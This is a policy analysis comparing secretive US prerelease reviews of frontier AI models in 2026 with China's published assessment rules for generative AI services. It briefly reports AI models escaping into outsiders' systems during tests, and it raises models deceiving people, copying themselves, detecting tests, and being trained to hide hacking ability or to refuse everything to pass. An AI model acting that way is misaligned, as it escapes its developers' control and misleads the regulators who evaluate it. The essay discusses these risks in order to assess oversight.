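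In late June, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models and limit early access to partners that the government had vetted. OpenAI agreed and released the models publicly on July 9. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week gated rollout to roughly 100 approved organizations. Nobody has published the criteria for choosing them.

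A two-week staged release is a modest restriction. It gave selected defenders a head start and hurt OpenAI far less than a shutdown would have. It was clearly a better way to handle a model with strong cyber capabilities than what had happened to Anthropic.

It is harder to judge how free OpenAI was to refuse. No known order made an earlier public launch illegal, but the Commerce Department had shown only weeks before what it could do to a company's products. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, suggests that the companies probably thought resisting would hurt them more than complying. This is an inference about their motives, but a reasonable one, because even a company that agreed with the government's concerns would have had trouble ignoring such a recent example.

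### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary review framework by its August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

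The White House decided not to publish its AI framework and would share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Other developers, researchers and allied governments had to guess what it contained. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

Smaller companies therefore had to decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms they couldn't read. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that firms left out of the briefing would stay out of the review too. In September, Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that groups on the left and right wanted the text published. A company that knows the terms can plan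 its launch around them, which gives it an advantage over a newcomer that may not learn them until an official calls.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that companies don't have to publish results or say whether they take part. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. Without a published result, outsiders such as a hospital choosing a model can know that the review took place, but not what the government tested or whether it asked for changes.

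### The lawsuit over the records

On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four federal agencies for the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for the reviews. It sued the agencies on September 1. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the process.

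The government refused to hand over any of the records on October 30. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that it did so despite an agreement reached with the group in September. An index of the withheld records gives the best available view of the system, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes it:

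| Records | Dates | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority, seven pages | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved partners, 46 pages | June 25 to September 17 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

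The dates show that officials were approving partners more than a month before the framework existed. The government said it took the names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed customers and officials approved them. An approved bank or security company gains a commercial advantage because it gets a stronger model before its competitors do.

The government's reasons for secrecy also seem to have changed. In August a White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". This implied that the framework, unlike the capability threshold, was unclassified. But in October the government withheld the framework, partly under the exemption for classified national security information, and warned of "grave damage" if it were released. Officials may have classified the final text after August, or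 parts of it may quote classified material, but the two positions are hard to reconcile without an explanation. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

The framework's coverage is also uncertain. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as covering models whose developers don't release their code. But the group hasn't seen the framework's text, and Axios reported that open-source models came up at the August meeting. If the description is right, the review doesn't cover open-source models, which nobody can recall after release.

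### The September accord and what followed

On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

On December 3, administration officials met the signatories to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. By December 31, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for stopping its models from entering other systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

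These controls address a problem that has already occurred. In 2026, models from three of the six companies got into outsiders' systems during tests. An auditor might catch a badly configured sandbox before the next accident. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the announced steps lets anyone outside the company stop a release.

The government's civilian testers have meanwhile become somewhat less independent of the White House. CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements, now has "superintelligence" in its name and uses the initials CAISSI. Two former government officials said a White House office recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings,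 while others think the move could bring the center more attention and money. The center has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

The center has also stopped publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy wrote that days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told the center to stop, and Congress began asking about it in August. Published assessments could have offset some of the framework's secrecy.

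### Is this licensing without published rules?

In July, Smith told Fortune, "What we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules." His criticism deserves attention because he supports prerelease assessment and thought the government was right to act on Fable. He objected to the tools the government used and to the lack of rules that would let businesses plan. Microsoft has an interest in reliable supply because it sells other companies' models as well as its own, though its customers share that interest.

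Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long opposed heavy regulation of technology, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, Semafor reported. His description matches the restriction on Anthropic. From June 12 to June 30, the company couldn't lawfully offer its two models to foreign users without the government's permission, which fits the definition of a license, though the government imposed the requirement after the release. The GPT-5.6 delay and the August framework are not licenses in law, since the delay was a request and a company can legally decline the framework. But the export-control power makes both harder to refuse.

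The administration defends the review partly by saying that it is voluntary. Officials also argue that some of the evaluation must stay secret for national security, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. The order never required publication, and the White House told Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies than the first three.

The argument for keeping test tasks and exact thresholds secret is strong, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. A list of what the NSA can and can't measure would also help foreign governments. Even *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, accepts that some details should stay classified. But these reasons don't justify hiding how long a review may last, how a company joins, or how many models have gone through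 it.

De Mooy's five questions are a good way to separate the secrets worth keeping from the rest. She accepts from the start that prerelease security review is reasonable in principle.

She first asks what makes a model covered. For decades, the government has published simple thresholds for export controls, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes a similar public threshold for AI, based on compute or capability, with secret tests for models that meet it. Marlow would then know before training ended that Heron was likely to face review, but not what the NSA would ask the model to do. This seems the best answer to the administration's security argument, because it protects the tests and still gives companies notice.

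The order allows up to 30 days for a review, but the GPT-5.6 delay showed that nobody outside knows when that period starts or what justifies an extension. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. She would limit the outcomes to five: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named law. The list is useful and would have given the GPT-5.6 rollout a proper legal form. The automatic release has the same weakness as deemed approval in the American AI Security Act.

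Her third question, who gets early access and by what criteria, deserves more attention than it gets. Approving partners can shape an industry as much as approving models. Small firms, universities and independent researchers are unlikely to be on a developer's list of important customers, so they would be at a disadvantage even if officials treated everyone on the list fairly. The criteria could be published without naming every partner, since a full list might help attackers choose which accounts to steal.

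De Mooy also asks what a developer can do if it thinks a decision is wrong. The order offers no appeal. Anthropic could have sued over the export controls, but its models would probably have stayed offline during the case, and it needed the government's cooperation to restore them. Written reasons and a quick appeal to a different authority would have helped more than a yearlong lawsuit.

Finally, she suggests publishing yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, and promptly notifying the public whenever the government restricts a model. A foreign intelligence service would probably gain little from knowing, for example, that the NSA had reviewed nine models and delayed two, but Congress could use the figures to see whether the reviews ever changed anything.

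The administration could publish a rough screen for the first of the five questions and reveal much more about the other four without exposing any tests. The charge of regulation without published rules is therefore largely correct, even though most of the system isn't licensing in the legal sense.

### China's assessment before launch

China's rules come closer to a license, at least for public services. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices.

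Providers generally can't launch until the CAC accepts their filing, though the written rules make filing sound like a notification. Baidu, for example, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until August 31, after the authorities had cleared it and several competitors.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the basic security requirements since November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

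- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, along with terrorism and pornography;
- discrimination;
- commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets;
- violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation;
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy, such as medical advice.

The developer builds three banks of test questions, updates them regularly, and draws a random sample from each.

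| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The third bank prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. It includes questions about Chinese politics, history and culture, which a cautious chatbot might avoid. American proposals could use the same idea. If a licensing authority tested only whether Heron refused dangerous requests, Marlow could pass by making it refuse all questions about network security, including those from a hospital trying to repair its own systems.

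A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 sampled questions and still pass the first test. In the second test, a model that would refuse 93% of the questions in the full bank has about a 10% chance of reaching the 95% pass mark in a sample of 300. A developer that could draw new samples and report only the best result would pass much more often.

Most importantly, these tests check only a finished service's output. They don't measure what a model could do with its safeguards removed, how it behaves as an agent, or whether it can tell it is being tested. Heron could pass all three tests and still be able to take over a hospital network. An earlier technical document, from 2024, told providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware and weapons, but it set no tests for those abilities.

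### Who runs the Chinese tests

The provider can assess its own service or hire an outside body. It submits the results to the provincial office, along with material such as its question banks and list of blocked keywords. Officials examine the documents and question the model themselves before the CAC completes the filing. The process resembles American drug review, though the CAC and the FDA look for very different things.

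The published standard doesn't make the outcome predictable. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024), an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that officials came to its office to run the tests. The company failed the first time and got no clear explanation, asked its competitors what might have gone wrong, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This single anonymous account can't show how common such failures are.

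The CAC announced that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or about 20 a month. The system can therefore handle many applications. The CAC publishes approvals but not refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it rejects a service or how many companies give up.

In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that trade tensions with the United States had led the CAC to hold up AI features that Apple planned to offer in China with Alibaba. If the report is correct, officials can delay a product for political reasons even when a detailed standard sets out the tests.

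The rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. They also regulate services rather than model weights, so a developer could publish weights for the rest of the world without meeting them. Companies that build a product on a model that has already completed the process can usually complete a simpler local registration, which spares small firms from repeating the full assessment. The same arrangement would be sensible for the ten-person company that adapts an open model to read X-rays.

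### Criteria, deadlines, scope and appeal

| Review | Published criteria | Deadline | Scope | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | None, and the threshold is classified | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Cyber capabilities of models that developers submit | None in the executive order |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | None | 90 minutes to comply, lifted after 18 days | Two models, after release | Court, but Anthropic didn't sue |
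| GPT-5.6 delay | None | None published, lasted about two weeks | One model family | No formal decision to challenge |
| China's assessment and filing | Listed risks, sample sizes and pass marks | No clear limit on the whole process, which can take months | Public services in mainland China | General administrative law, with no special appeal |

China's experience suggests that published pass marks help companies prepare but don't by themselves limit officials' discretion. To limit that discretion, a law also needs a deadline, written reasons for every refusal, and an appeal to someone other than the official who refused.

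The right amount of secrecy depends on the kind of test. A Chinese developer that trains its chatbot to pass the published content tests has done roughly what the government wanted, because the tested behavior is the goal. If Marlow trained Heron to fail a published hacking test, an attacker might still be able to bring out the ability, so an American authority would have to keep its hacking tasks secret.
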